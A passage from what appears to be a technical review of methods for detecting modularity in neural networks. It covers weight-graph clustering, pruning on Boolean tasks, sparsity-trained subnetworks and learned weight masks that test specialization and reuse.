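For each measure, they found the division of a layer that gave the highest $Q$. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groups of neurons, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. Neurons that respond to similar inputs often don't have similar effects, and vice versa. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that part can't be a sign of anything learned. The agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training.

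A graph of absolute weights mixes the two ideas, since each hidden neuron has edges both to the neurons that feed it and to the neurons it feeds. When the two ideas would give different clusters, the graph's clusters need not match either set. Lange and colleagues did no ablations, so they can't say which kind of cluster would be closer to a module. They also used only MNIST, and they concede that it is unclear whether digit recognition has a meaningful modular solution.

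### Whether a network is a weighted graph

A more basic objection is that turning a neural network into a weighted graph requires choosing what the vertices and edges stand for, and the usual choice discards much of what determines the network's behaviour. Suppose neuron A feeds B and C equally, and D adds B's value and subtracts C's. If B and C have no other inputs, A has no effect on D, but the graph shows two strong paths from A to D. A pixel that is black in every image also sends nothing to the next layer, however large its weights, but the graph counts those weights like any others.

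Rescaling a network's weights can even change the graph without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose a hidden neuron, which turns negative totals into zero, has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes these weights 20 and 0.2, but the network's output stays the same for every input. In the graph, the neuron is now strongly connected to the layer before it and only weakly connected to the layer after it. Filan and colleagues point out this problem. When they train networks specifically to be clusterable, they correct for it by fixing the size of each hidden neuron's incoming weights, but they describe no such correction for their ordinary perceptrons.

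The shuffled controls don't remove the difficulty, because shuffling a layer evens out the differences between neurons with large weights and neurons with small ones. A trained network could therefore differ from its shuffles partly because of the scale of individual neurons' weights. The shuffles that preserved the pattern of connections are a better control in this respect, since every neuron kept the same number of connections, and the trained networks still had lower n-cuts than these shuffles. A stricter control would also preserve each neuron's total connection strength.

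One reply is that the graph only needs to be useful. If absolute weights were unrelated to function, clusters based on them should be no more important than random groups, but Hod and colleagues found that some were more important. In those tests, clusters based on weights alone also did about as well overall as clusters based on activity. This was unexpected because the weights contain no information about how the network behaves on real images. These results are a fair defence of using the graph to find groups worth examining, as the team recommends, but they don't show that the n-cut measures how modular a network is.

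Filan accepts much of the objection in his thesis. He writes that it is far from obvious that a graph should have one vertex per neuron, and suggests using patterns of activity across many neurons as vertices instead. He also still considers the exact role of the clusters unclear. Language models present a further problem because their attention layers compute how strongly one word influences another separately for each text, so there is no fixed weight between two positions to use as an edge. A graph with separate vertices for every word would also have to repeat the same layers many times.

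## Small networks whose subtasks are known in advance

Methods for finding modules are easier to judge on networks whose internal structure researchers already know. Nobody knows whether a good digit reader ought to contain modules, so when a method finds none, either the method or the network could be the reason. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make networks with known structure. Researchers can translate a simple program directly into weights, or train an ordinary network while forcing its internal steps to match a chosen mechanism. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used a strict form of this training to make *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their training also stops everything outside the chosen mechanism from affecting the output.

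In a looser approach, researchers fix only the task. They build it from known parts, train a network on it and check whether their method recovers those parts. This is closer to the situation with real networks, but the network may solve the task in a way the researchers didn't plan, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the method failed.

### Boolean tasks with known parts

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, took this approach with Boolean functions, which turn one list of zeros and ones into another. They drew each task as a diagram of simple gates (AND, OR and a gate that copies its input), with connections that either pass on a value or flip it. A sub-function is a group of gates with many connections among themselves and few to the rest. Two sub-functions are input-separable if they use different inputs, and a sub-function is reused if its results feed at least two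 places higher up. Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), in *How Can Knowledge of a Task’s Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, found that knowing such parts can be useful, since networks built from reused modules do especially well when data are scarce.

The simplest task in the 2023 paper has four inputs and four outputs. Outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ depend only on $x_1$ and $x_2$, while $y_3$ and $y_4$ depend only on $x_3$ and $x_4$. For example, $y_1$ could be $x_1$ AND $x_2$, and $y_2$ could be $x_1$ OR $x_2$, with the same two functions applied to $x_3$ and $x_4$ to give $y_3$ and $y_4$. Patil and colleagues trained fully connected networks on all 16 input combinations, with some noise, until every answer was right.

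In such a network, every input has paths to every output. To see whether training had kept the two halves of the task apart, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path and added up the products for all paths from input $i$ to output $j$:

$$\pi(i,j)=\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{w \text{ on path}} |w|$$

If the halves were separate, the total from $x_1$ to $y_3$ would be much smaller than the total from $x_1$ to $y_1$. The tests covered nine architectures, with one to three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 neurons. The paths between the halves were significantly weaker than those within them in networks with one hidden layer, but not in the deeper networks.

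Yet the deeper networks answered perfectly, so changing $x_1$ never changed their answer for $y_3$. The paths from $x_1$ to $y_3$ must have largely cancelled out, or at least had too little combined effect to change an answer. Absolute weights can't show this, which was also a problem with the graphs of image classifiers. After ordinary training, the subtasks were therefore not visible in the sizes of the weights, although the networks' behaviour kept them perfectly separate.

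Reuse was just as hard to detect. In another task, four inputs feed three gates, those three feed two more, and those two feed 16 outputs. A network with hidden layers of only three and two neurons can learn this task, but in wider networks, the number of neurons needed to account for 90% of the path strength was always close to the full width of the layer.

### Pruning neurons, then connections

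Patil and colleagues next tried to make the structure visible by pruning. They repeatedly deleted the smallest weights, retrained the network for as long as before and checked whether it still matched the original accuracy. If it didn't, they returned to the last version that did and halved the share of weights to delete. They continued until they couldn't remove even one more weight.

Pruning revealed the two halves of the four-input task. In the reuse task, it usually reduced the second hidden layer to the correct two neurons but left too many neurons in the first. Patil and colleagues suspect that the early rounds of pruning remove a few connections from every neuron, so that none keeps the dense connections a reused part may need.

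They therefore pruned whole neurons first, using the importance score

$$S_i=\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\,a_i\right|,$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activity. This estimates how much the loss would change if the activity were zero. Once no more neurons could go, they pruned the remaining connections. The resulting networks showed both separate inputs and reuse.

In the four-input example, a network with one hidden layer of 24 neurons has 192 weights, but two hidden neurons are enough. $h_1$ can add $x_1$ and $x_2$. A total of at least 1 turns on $y_2$, and a total of 2 also turns on $y_1$. $h_2$ does the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Keeping only these two neurons leaves 16 weights. Eight of these connect the two halves and can also be pruned. The other eight are necessary because every input needs an outgoing connection and every output needs an incoming one.

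Repeated retraining produces a new network, whose structure is evidence about the task and efficient ways to perform it, but the original dense network may have worked differently. The method therefore suits Patil and colleagues, who want to discover the structure of the task, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an existing network has modules. It also takes a lot of computation. For each network, they tried 70 combinations of pruning settings, each with many rounds of retraining, and kept the sparsest result.

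### Grouping what remains

Spectral clustering divides a whole network at once, but Patil and colleagues clustered each layer separately. For each neuron, they listed the neurons in later layers that it could reach through surviving connections, assuming that neurons with similar lists serve the same sub-function. Their algorithm starts with every neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, which gives a division for every possible number of clusters.

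To choose among these divisions, they adapted $Q$, the standard score for dense grouping, to use distances between neurons' lists instead of connections:

$$Q_{\text{dist}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(A_{ii}-\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}A_{ij}\Big]^2\right)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of the total distance that lies between members of clusters $i$ and $j$. The members of a good cluster are close together, so the best division has the lowest score. In the pruned four-input network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ reach $h_1$, $y_1$ and $y_2$, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ reach $h_2$, $y_3$ and $y_4$. The distance is 0 between inputs in the same pair and 1 between inputs in different pairs. Dividing the inputs into these two pairs gives a score of −0.5, and splitting one of the pairs raises it to −0.375.

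The score is unreliable at the smallest and largest possible numbers of clusters. A single cluster always scores 0, and a clustering that puts every neuron in its own cluster never scores above 0, even when the neurons belong together. In one network, all four inputs belonged to the same sub-function, but the score was lowest for four separate clusters.

Patil and colleagues added a test for these cases. If one neuron reaches $o_i$ of the $g$ later neurons and another reaches $o_j$, they would have about $o_i o_j/g$ in common by chance. The test treats them as separable if they share fewer. It can also compare whole clusters, by combining the later neurons that each cluster's members reach. In the example, each pair of inputs reaches three of the six later neurons, so the pairs would share about 1.5 by chance. They share none, so the two clusters stay apart. But $x_1$ and $x_2$ share all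 three, so there is no reason to split them. The test is lenient because any shortfall counts, however small. Statistical significance matters only when the results point both to a single cluster and to completely separate neurons.

The last step joins clusters from neighbouring layers. For the Boolean tasks, two clusters merge if at least 90% of the connections leaving the lower one go to the upper one, and at least 90% of those entering the upper one come from the lower one. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore join $h_1$, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ join them because all their connections come from $h_1$. The other five neurons form a second group. No connection runs between the groups, so disabling one can't affect the other. The groups are modules in the strict sense because they would pass a test of double dissociation.

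### When recovery succeeds and fails

Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials on each of four validation tasks, varying the networks' width, depth and random starting weights. Their method recovered the right structure in all 36 trials on the task with input-separable sub-functions, in 35 on the task with a reused sub-function, and in all 36 on the task with both. The remaining task had no separable parts, and the method correctly found a single group every time. This control shows that the method doesn't always divide a network.

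These rates are somewhat optimistic because Patil and colleagues tuned their training and clustering settings on the same four tasks. The settings had a large effect on the results. Of the four scores they compared for choosing the number of clusters, two gave a success rate of 99% and the other two gave 49%.

The method recovered sub-functions less reliably in several situations. In a task with five levels, when networks had too few layers, it found the sub-functions that handled separate inputs but merged everything above them into one group. Sub-functions that fed only a few outputs were harder to find than those with many uses. When two sub-functions shared more of their inputs, the early hidden neurons tended to fall into a single group. When they shared all their inputs, some networks had a structure that matched no valid diagram of the task.

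The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affected how often the method succeeded. In networks with three hidden layers, the method recovered the reused sub-function in 25% to 50% of trials at the lowest rate. At the highest rate, it recovered the sub-function in every trial where training worked. Patil and colleagues found that low rates leave too many connections in place.

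The method also worked on a simple image task in which networks received two handwritten digits together and had ten outputs for each. Patil and colleagues report two completely separate groups in 31 of 36 trials, though their appendix gives the number as 33. In a harder task, networks had to recognize two digits from 0 to 7, treat each as three bits and compute three Boolean functions of those bits. The method usually found the three groups of outputs. Only deeper networks showed separate groups for reading the two digits, and in networks of every depth the middle layers usually formed one group. All these networks were at least 98% accurate, so high accuracy did not guarantee the planned structure.

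Some trials may count as failures only because they didn't recover the diagram the designers intended. A Boolean function can have several valid diagrams, and many unsuccessful trials recovered one with a few more connections than the intended diagram. The number of valid interpretations can be large even for a small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, then tested every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR correctly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

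In their larger set of experiments, no network had just one such interpretation, and preferring the sparsest subnetwork did not narrow the choice to one. The number of interpretations fell as networks learned more tasks at once, up to four tasks. Patil and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by pruning heavily. In the eight-weight example, every weight is necessary, so only one subnetwork can do the whole task. But the dense network it was pruned from could have contained many such subnetworks.

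### One subnetwork for each rule

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) encouraged sparsity during a single training run instead of repeatedly pruning and retraining. Their network learned five rules at once: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The inputs $a$ and $b$ were seven-bit numbers, from 0 to 127, and each answer was the last seven bits of the result. The network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and 194,700 weights. Each rule had its own seven outputs, but the rules shared all the hidden layers.

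A penalty in the loss, proportional to the average absolute weight in each layer's weight matrix, pushed unneeded weights towards zero. After training, Shi and colleagues set each weight $q$ to zero by itself and measured the average squared change in the outputs $f_r$ for each rule $r$:

$$S_{r,q}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|f_r(x)-f_r^{(-q)}(x)\big\|^2$$

For each rule, the researchers made a mask that kept the highest-scoring quarter of the weights in each matrix, except those with practically no effect. They set all the other weights to zero in a single step and left the biases unchanged. They call the resulting subnetwork a functional token.

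Without the penalty, the subnetworks kept about a quarter of the weights and lost some accuracy on their own rules. A mild penalty ($l=1$) made them much more accurate at a similar size. At $l=5$, they were far smaller and almost as accurate as the full network. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights but rarely removes them, produced larger and less accurate subnetworks. Each condition used 30 networks.

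In a separate benchmark of three networks with much shorter training, the subnetworks kept an average of 95.3% of the full network's accuracy on their own rules. This figure is inflated because accuracy here means the share of correct bits, and answering zero for every bit would be right about 60% of the time on average over the five rules. That baseline is about 50% for addition, 57% for $ab$ and $a(a+b)$, and 69% for the squares, whose second-lowest bit is always zero. The full networks averaged 76.4%, which puts the subnetworks at about 73%, so they kept roughly three quarters of the full networks' advantage over always answering zero.

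Shi and colleagues also found that each subnetwork did worse on the other rules, and they interpret this as specialization. But their method guarantees this result. An output weight affects only one output, so it scores zero for every rule that doesn't use that output. The mask for addition therefore removes all the output weights of the other four rules. Their outputs then depend only on fixed biases, so they are the same for every input. This would happen however thoroughly the hidden layers mixed the rules.

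Any accuracy left on the other rules is what a constant answer would get, which can be high. In a second set of tasks, each input bit was 1 only 30% of the time, so always answering 0 for the AND of two bits was right in 91% of cases. Shi and colleagues saw similar drops on those logic tasks, on arithmetic with pictures of digits and in a small transformer, but these repeats have the same weakness. A better test would mask only the hidden layers, or remove the addition subnetwork and check whether the other rules still work. They did neither, so their results show that each subnetwork is sufficient for its own rule, but not that it is specific to that rule.

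### Shared early layers and specialized later ones

The importance scores in the hidden layers are better evidence of specialization. For each selected weight, Shi and colleagues calculated the share $p_r$ of its importance that belonged to each rule, after adjusting for the size of the rule's outputs. With five rules, the weight's concentration is

$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\tfrac15}{1-\tfrac15}.$$

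This is 0 if the weight matters equally to all five rules, 0.375 if it matters equally to two and not to the others, and 1 if it matters to only one. The layer's score, $M$, is the average of $z$, with more important weights counting for more.

In the weights leading into the third hidden layer, the median $M$ was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 at $l=1$ and 0.883 at $l=5$. A weight with about 95% of its importance in one rule would score 0.88. Doubling the penalty to $l=10$ did not raise the median further. Specialization also grew during training, with the median at $l=5$ rising from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. The weights leading into the second layer became moderately specialized, and those leading into the first remained mostly shared.

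Shi and colleagues suggest that the early layers compute features that several rules need, and that later layers make the rules' effects easier to separate. The position of the layers may explain part of the pattern. A weight near the input can influence every rule through the layers that follow, whereas a weight leading into the last hidden layer affects only one neuron there. If the penalty has left that neuron connected to only one rule's outputs, the weight can affect only that rule. Applying the same analysis to untrained networks with equally sparse weights would show how much of the difference between layers comes from learning.

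Shi and colleagues multiplied the loss for one rule by five and compared the results with equal weighting. Emphasizing $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ improved accuracy on all five rules, while emphasizing either square improved accuracy on that rule and lowered the average on the others. Emphasizing addition lowered accuracy even on addition. Giving a rule more weight therefore didn't simply enlarge its subnetwork and shrink the others. These results suggest that the rules share computation, which fits the weak specialization of the early layers.

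### Recombining the parts

Shi and colleagues also tried to rebuild the composite rule $a(a+b)$ from the subnetworks for simpler rules, without further training. In one version, the addition subnetwork computed $a+b$, and the multiplication subnetwork then received that result together with $a$. With $a=5$ and $b=3$, the two steps are $5+3=8$ and $8\times5=40$. In the other version, separate subnetworks computed $a^2$ and $ab$, here 25 and 15, and the addition subnetwork added them. The researchers rounded each intermediate result to zeros and ones before passing it on.

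Both versions worked, and the two-step version, addition followed by multiplication, was slightly more accurate at every penalty strength. At $l=5$ and $l=10$, both matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on $a(a+b)$, presumably because the network had learned the simpler rules better. The subnetworks can therefore work on inputs that come from other subnetworks, which is a stronger test than repeating the original task.

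Successful recombination is still weak evidence of modularity. It also worked without a sparsity penalty, when the subnetworks were much larger and less specialized. In principle, one could do the same thing with the whole network, without masks, by running it on $a$ and $b$, reading off the sum, feeding that back in with $a$, and reading the multiplication outputs. Shi and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear whether isolating the subnetworks helped.

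### From sparse toys to large networks

Both experiments created favourable conditions for modules. Patil and colleagues chose tasks with separable parts and pruned as far as accuracy allowed, and Shi and colleagues gave each rule its own outputs and penalized every weight. Béna and Goodman found that specialization appeared only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mainly when the network's resources were tightly limited.

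A pruning method can recover real modules when it has these advantages, as it did for the halves of the simplest Boolean tasks. Without them, the same measurements showed no significant separation in the weights of the deeper unpruned Boolean networks, and the subnetworks from unpenalized arithmetic networks were large and lost accuracy. Some researchers train language models to be sparse, but a large model trained without such pressure is more like these dense networks, and nobody can list all its subtasks in advance.

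## Learned weight masks that isolate one task

Researchers can use a mask to search for a chosen function in an ordinary trained network, without first retraining the network or pruning it to a few weights. Csordás and colleagues use the LSTM to illustrate the advantage of masking weights over clustering neurons. An LSTM is a network that reads its input in steps and carries a memory from one step to the next. Its gates are neurons that control what enters and leaves the memory. One set of weights connects the gates to the current input, and another connects them to the network's state from the previous step. A computation driven by the input and one driven by the state can therefore use the same gate without sharing any weights.

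### How to train a mask

The target task for a mask is usually a subset of the original training data, such as the addition problems for a network that can also multiply. With the network's weights frozen, the researchers give each weight $w_i$ an adjustable number, its logit $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping the weight:

$$p_i=\sigma(l_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a logit of 2.2 means 90%, which is where training starts. At each training step, the computer draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for every weight and calculates

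$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(l_i-\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right).$$

This is called Gumbel-sigmoid sampling. The weight keeps its full value if $s_i$ is above 0.5 and becomes zero otherwise. With a logit of 2.2, for example, draws of 0.5 and 0.9 give $s_i=0.58$, so the weight is kept, while draws of 0.2 and 0.9 give $s_i=0.37$, so it becomes zero. The probability of keeping the weight is exactly $\sigma(l_i)$. Csordás and colleagues allow only zeros and ones because a mask with values in between could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

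A yes-or-no choice gives training no slope to follow, since moving $s_i$ from 0.60 to 0.61 changes nothing. The usual way round this is the straight-through estimator:

$$b_i=[\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}-s_i]_{\text{stop}}+s_i$$

Here $b_i$ is the number that multiplies the weight, and $\mathbb{1}_{s_i>0.5}$ is 1 if $s_i$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. When the network computes its output, the two copies of $s_i$ cancel and leave a 0 or a 1. When the training algorithm computes slopes, it treats the bracket as a constant, so it treats $b_i$ as changing at the same rate as $s_i$. This makes the slopes approximate, but the approximation enters each logit's slope only once, so the errors don't build up from layer to layer.

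Training minimizes the error on the target task plus a penalty, $\alpha\sum_i l_i$. The penalty pushes all logits down equally, and the task error pushes back up only the logits of weights that the target task needs. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

The result can depend on $\alpha$. If it is too low, unneeded weights stay in the mask and two functions seem to share more than they do, while if it is too high, the mask loses weights that the task needs. To set it, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on the full task, raised $\alpha$ until performance began to fall, and then lowered it slightly until the network kept, for example, 95% of its original performance.

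They also trained pairs of masks separately for the same target in image classifiers, and the two masks overlapped by 93% on average. They then masked only the early layers or only the late layers of several networks. Accuracy usually fell only a little, so the masked layers still worked with the unmasked ones. This suggests that masking had not changed the computation much, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison with random networks.

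### Specialization, reuse and overlap

Csordás and colleagues looked for specialization, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function. Reuse would make learning more efficient because, for example, one set of weights for multiplication could learn from every multiplication in the training data.

One test of separation is to invert a mask, removing the weights it had kept and restoring those it had removed. If addition has its own weights, inverting its mask should make the network lose addition and keep multiplication. Inversion works only when the two tasks use disjoint weights, since removing shared weights damages both.

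The overlap between two masks can also be measured directly. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of weights they keep, the two measures are

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad \text{IoMin}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of weights that two functions share by the number that either one uses. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same number by the size of the smaller function's set of weights. In one experiment, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If addition used 100 weights and multiplication used those same 100 plus 280 others, IoU would be $100/380=0.26$, while IoMin would be 1. IoU can therefore be low just because one function uses many more weights than the other, even if the larger set contains the whole smaller set. Csordás and colleagues relied mostly on changes in accuracy rather than these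 measures, because it is seldom clear how much overlap to expect.

### Addition and multiplication

The test of specialization used networks that added or multiplied two numbers from 0 to 99 and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and two further inputs specified the operation. One network was an LSTM. The other was a feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, and its layers had 2,000 neurons each.

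With only the addition weights in place, both networks still added perfectly but got at most 3% of multiplications right. With only the multiplication weights, they multiplied perfectly and got at most 2% of additions right. The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers.

Each mask is therefore sufficient for its own operation, but the inverted masks separated the operations poorly. Without the addition weights, the feedforward network had 13% accuracy on addition and 69% on multiplication, so this removal was at least partly selective. Without the multiplication weights, it had 20% accuracy on addition and 17% on multiplication. In the LSTM, removing either set of weights reduced accuracy on both operations to 6% or less. These results fall well short of a double dissociation, and Csordás and colleagues conclude only that there is some bias towards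 specialization.

Even the failure of each mask on the other operation is less informative than it looks. While the addition mask is training, the input that signals multiplication is always zero, so the weights from that input have no effect and the penalty removes them. With the addition mask, the feedforward network usually added when given multiplication problems. It could no longer receive the instruction to multiply, whether or not it had also lost the weights needed to do so.

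### The same addition twice

To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to calculate both $a+b$ and $c+d$, again keeping only the last two digits. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs, but the operation and the range of numbers were the same, so one adder in the hidden layers could have computed both. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, with the other set to zero, because it could not have used a single adder for both sums at once.

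The masks for the two sums shared few weights. This table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| What the researchers removed | Feedforward, $a+b$ | Feedforward, $c+d$ | LSTM, $a+b$ | LSTM, $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights except those for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| The weights for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| The weights for $c+d$ | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |
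| The hidden-layer weights for $a+b$ | 7 | 62 | 16 | 97 |
| The hidden-layer weights for $c+d$ | 63 | 8 | 99 | 16 |

The double dissociation in the second and third rows follows partly from the design. The two sums have separate inputs and outputs, so removing the weights for $a+b$ also disconnects $a$ and $b$ from the rest of the network. To avoid this problem, the last two rows show results with the mask inverted only in the hidden layers. In the input and output layers, the network keeps the weights selected by a mask for the whole task. The separation is weaker but still clear, especially in the LSTM. An LSTM that received the pairs one after the other, and so did not need to calculate both sums at once, gave similar results when the whole mask was inverted.

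Another version of the experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea of two modules. When the researchers inverted the hidden-layer masks but left the input and output layers unmasked, accuracy was around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. The networks apparently contained several subnetworks that could do the same addition, much as GPT-2 small has backup heads. The weights selected by the mask were enough to do the sum, but the intact network did not depend on them.

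To check that masks could detect reuse, Csordás and colleagues edited a trained network so that both pairs of numbers entered and left the hidden layers through identical weights. The hidden layers then could not distinguish the pairs, and the masks correctly showed almost complete sharing there. The low overlap in unedited networks is therefore not due to a method that always reports separation. The result also means that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the functions were alike.

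### Learning the same digits in scrambled images

The next experiment made it easy for a network to reuse what it had learned. The network was trained to recognize MNIST digits with their pixels scrambled in 11 fixed arrangements, one after another. Only the first layer needs to change between arrangements, since it can undo the scrambling and leave the later layers the same. Csordás and colleagues reset the first layer for each arrangement. In the later layers, they froze the weights that earlier arrangements used, and training could select either those or fresh ones.

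Sharing in the later layers was expected to be close to 100%, but it stayed below 20% while there were free weights. It became common only when the free weights ran out, which happened first in the small output layer. Sharing also rose substantially when the new masks started with a strong preference for old weights, at 88% probability against 27% for fresh ones. Reuse was therefore possible, but ordinary training did not lead to it because it had little benefit when there were plenty of spare weights.

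### Rules or remembered combinations

A network that has learned a rule as a reusable part should be able to generalize by applying it in new combinations. The SCAN dataset tests this with commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". In one version, the training data includes "jump" only by itself, and the test combines it with other words. Standard networks do badly on such tests. They may have learned the rules but not that "jump" works like other verbs, or they may have learned only to recognize particular combinations.

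To distinguish between these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, so the networks had seen "jump" in combination and could handle such commands. The researchers then trained masks on the restricted data, which still contained examples of every rule. If the networks had used general rules, the masks should have kept them. But the masked networks did much worse on the held-out combinations. In the LSTM, the mask trained without combinations of "jump" removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP".

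The same happened with five kinds of problem from the Mathematics Dataset, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations. Transformers learned each kind at every level of difficulty, but masks trained on easy problems removed weights that hard ones needed. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets contain some easy problems.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on weights for specific combinations instead of general rules. They are probably partly right, but the penalty removes any weight that the restricted examples don't need, including weights that only make correct answers more secure. A network with a general rule could therefore lose its margin for error and fail on longer or less familiar problems. The masked SCAN networks also did better on the held-out commands than networks trained only on the restricted data, so the surviving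 weights still carried something general.

### Weights for a single image class

Image classifiers seemed likely to share most of their weights across classes, since edges and textures help recognize many things. Csordás and colleagues trained masks for CIFAR-10 networks on nine of the ten classes and compared them with a mask trained on all ten. They left the missing class's connections in the output layer intact, so that any drop in performance would come from the layers that detect features.

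Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network, depending on the class, and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on other classes fell little. Without its "airplane" weights, the small network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, whose images often have the same blue background. The masks thus found class-specific weights, whereas Hod and colleagues' clusters of neurons had mostly shown no class-specific pattern.

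But training a mask on nine classes rewards removing weights that favour the tenth, because answering "cat" is always wrong when the training data contains no cats. Removing the weights specific to cats did improve accuracy on dogs. The experiment shows that removing a small set of weights can suppress a class, but those weights need not contain everything the network uses to recognize it.

### Why reuse might be difficult

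Overall, standard networks specialize to some extent but rarely reuse modules. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is routing, which means moving data to and from where it is needed. To use one adder for both sums, a network would have to bring $c$ and $d$ to it in the same format as $a$ and $b$, then send the result to a different output. In an ordinary network, the weights that move data also transform it unless they have a special structure that training seldom produces, so learning a second adder may be easier.

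Transformers can move data with attention, but this solves only part of the problem. In $a\times b+c\times d$, one layer could apply the same multiplier to both products. In $a\times b\times c$, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it takes place in a later layer, which has its own weights.

Later experiments tested this explanation by building routing into the network. *Block-Operations* (Dietz and Klakow, 2024) divided a network's activity into blocks that the network could copy unchanged from one place to another. The task was to add either of two pairs of digits, and some combinations were missing from the training data for the second pair. Ordinary feedforward networks got none of the missing combinations right, while networks with routing averaged 20.5%. Easier routing makes full reuse possible but not reliable, since 25 of 240 trials reached 100%, as did 9 of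 12 trials in the best designs.

*The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) modified a transformer so that every layer used the same weights and data could stay unchanged until it was needed. After training on arithmetic expressions up to five operations deep, the transformer got 98% right at depths of seven and eight, where none of the other networks did well. However, the designers had imposed reuse by making the layers identical. *CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) more directly supports the idea that formats matter. It tested transformers on new combinations of familiar functions and found that they represented the results of different groups of functions in compatible ways when they succeeded and in incompatible ways when they failed.

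### An underwater vehicle with shared controls

Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, applied masks to a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a chosen species, such as crabs or octopuses. The network, which came from Laux, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring*, estimates the future reward of each possible action, such as turning left or moving forward. It has two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and its inputs describe the vehicle's surroundings and the current task, with one input for each species. A smaller network, with layers of 32 neurons, collected coloured objects in a grid world called MiniGrid.

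For each task, Liu and colleagues trained a mask to reproduce the full network's reward estimates with as few weights as possible.

| | MiniGrid | Underwater simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Remaining weights that all tasks share | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Remaining weights specific to one task | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Task-specific weights attached to the task inputs | 81.25% | 85.46% |

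All the tasks used the same sensors and actions and required similar movements, which may explain why they shared weights despite the finding that networks don't reuse them. Csordás and colleagues had found that common inputs and outputs encourage sharing. The masks also kept most of the weights, so if the penalty was too weak, some of the apparent sharing may come from weights that no task needed.

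The task-specific weights are also concentrated at the task inputs partly because of how the masks are trained. While the crab mask is being trained, the octopus input is always zero, so its weights can't affect the result and the penalty tends to remove them. They can survive only in the octopus mask, which makes them task-specific by definition. The underwater controller has roughly 23,500 weights, so only about 230 were task-specific, and fewer than 40 of those were outside the task inputs.

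The masks generally preserved performance on their own tasks, though the MiniGrid mask for blue objects did less well. The underwater results are harder to judge because the full controller had learned a poor strategy, and both it and its subnetworks performed about equally on every task. Liu and colleagues suggest removing task-input weights from the full network as a next step. Until someone does this, the evidence mainly shows that the subnetworks are sufficient for their tasks.

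### Partial reuse in language models

Language models reuse more of their components across tasks than the small arithmetic networks did, at least when one counts attention heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, one about people's names and the other about coloured objects, shared about 78% of their important attention heads. But a head contains many thousands of weights, so two tasks could share a head and still use different weights inside it.

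There is less overlap at the level of single neurons. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared how 13 language models solved problems written in digits and in words. For each format, it selected the 1% of neurons that contributed most to the answer. The IoU between digits and English words averaged 0.145, which means that about a quarter of the selected neurons were the same. It averaged 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Random selections of the same size would have an IoU of about 0.005, so the models reuse some neurons. Models with more overlap between digits and English also solved more of the English problems (correlation 0.75). *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly found a small core of neurons that served symbols, code and word problems, and less important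 neurons that were more specific to one format.

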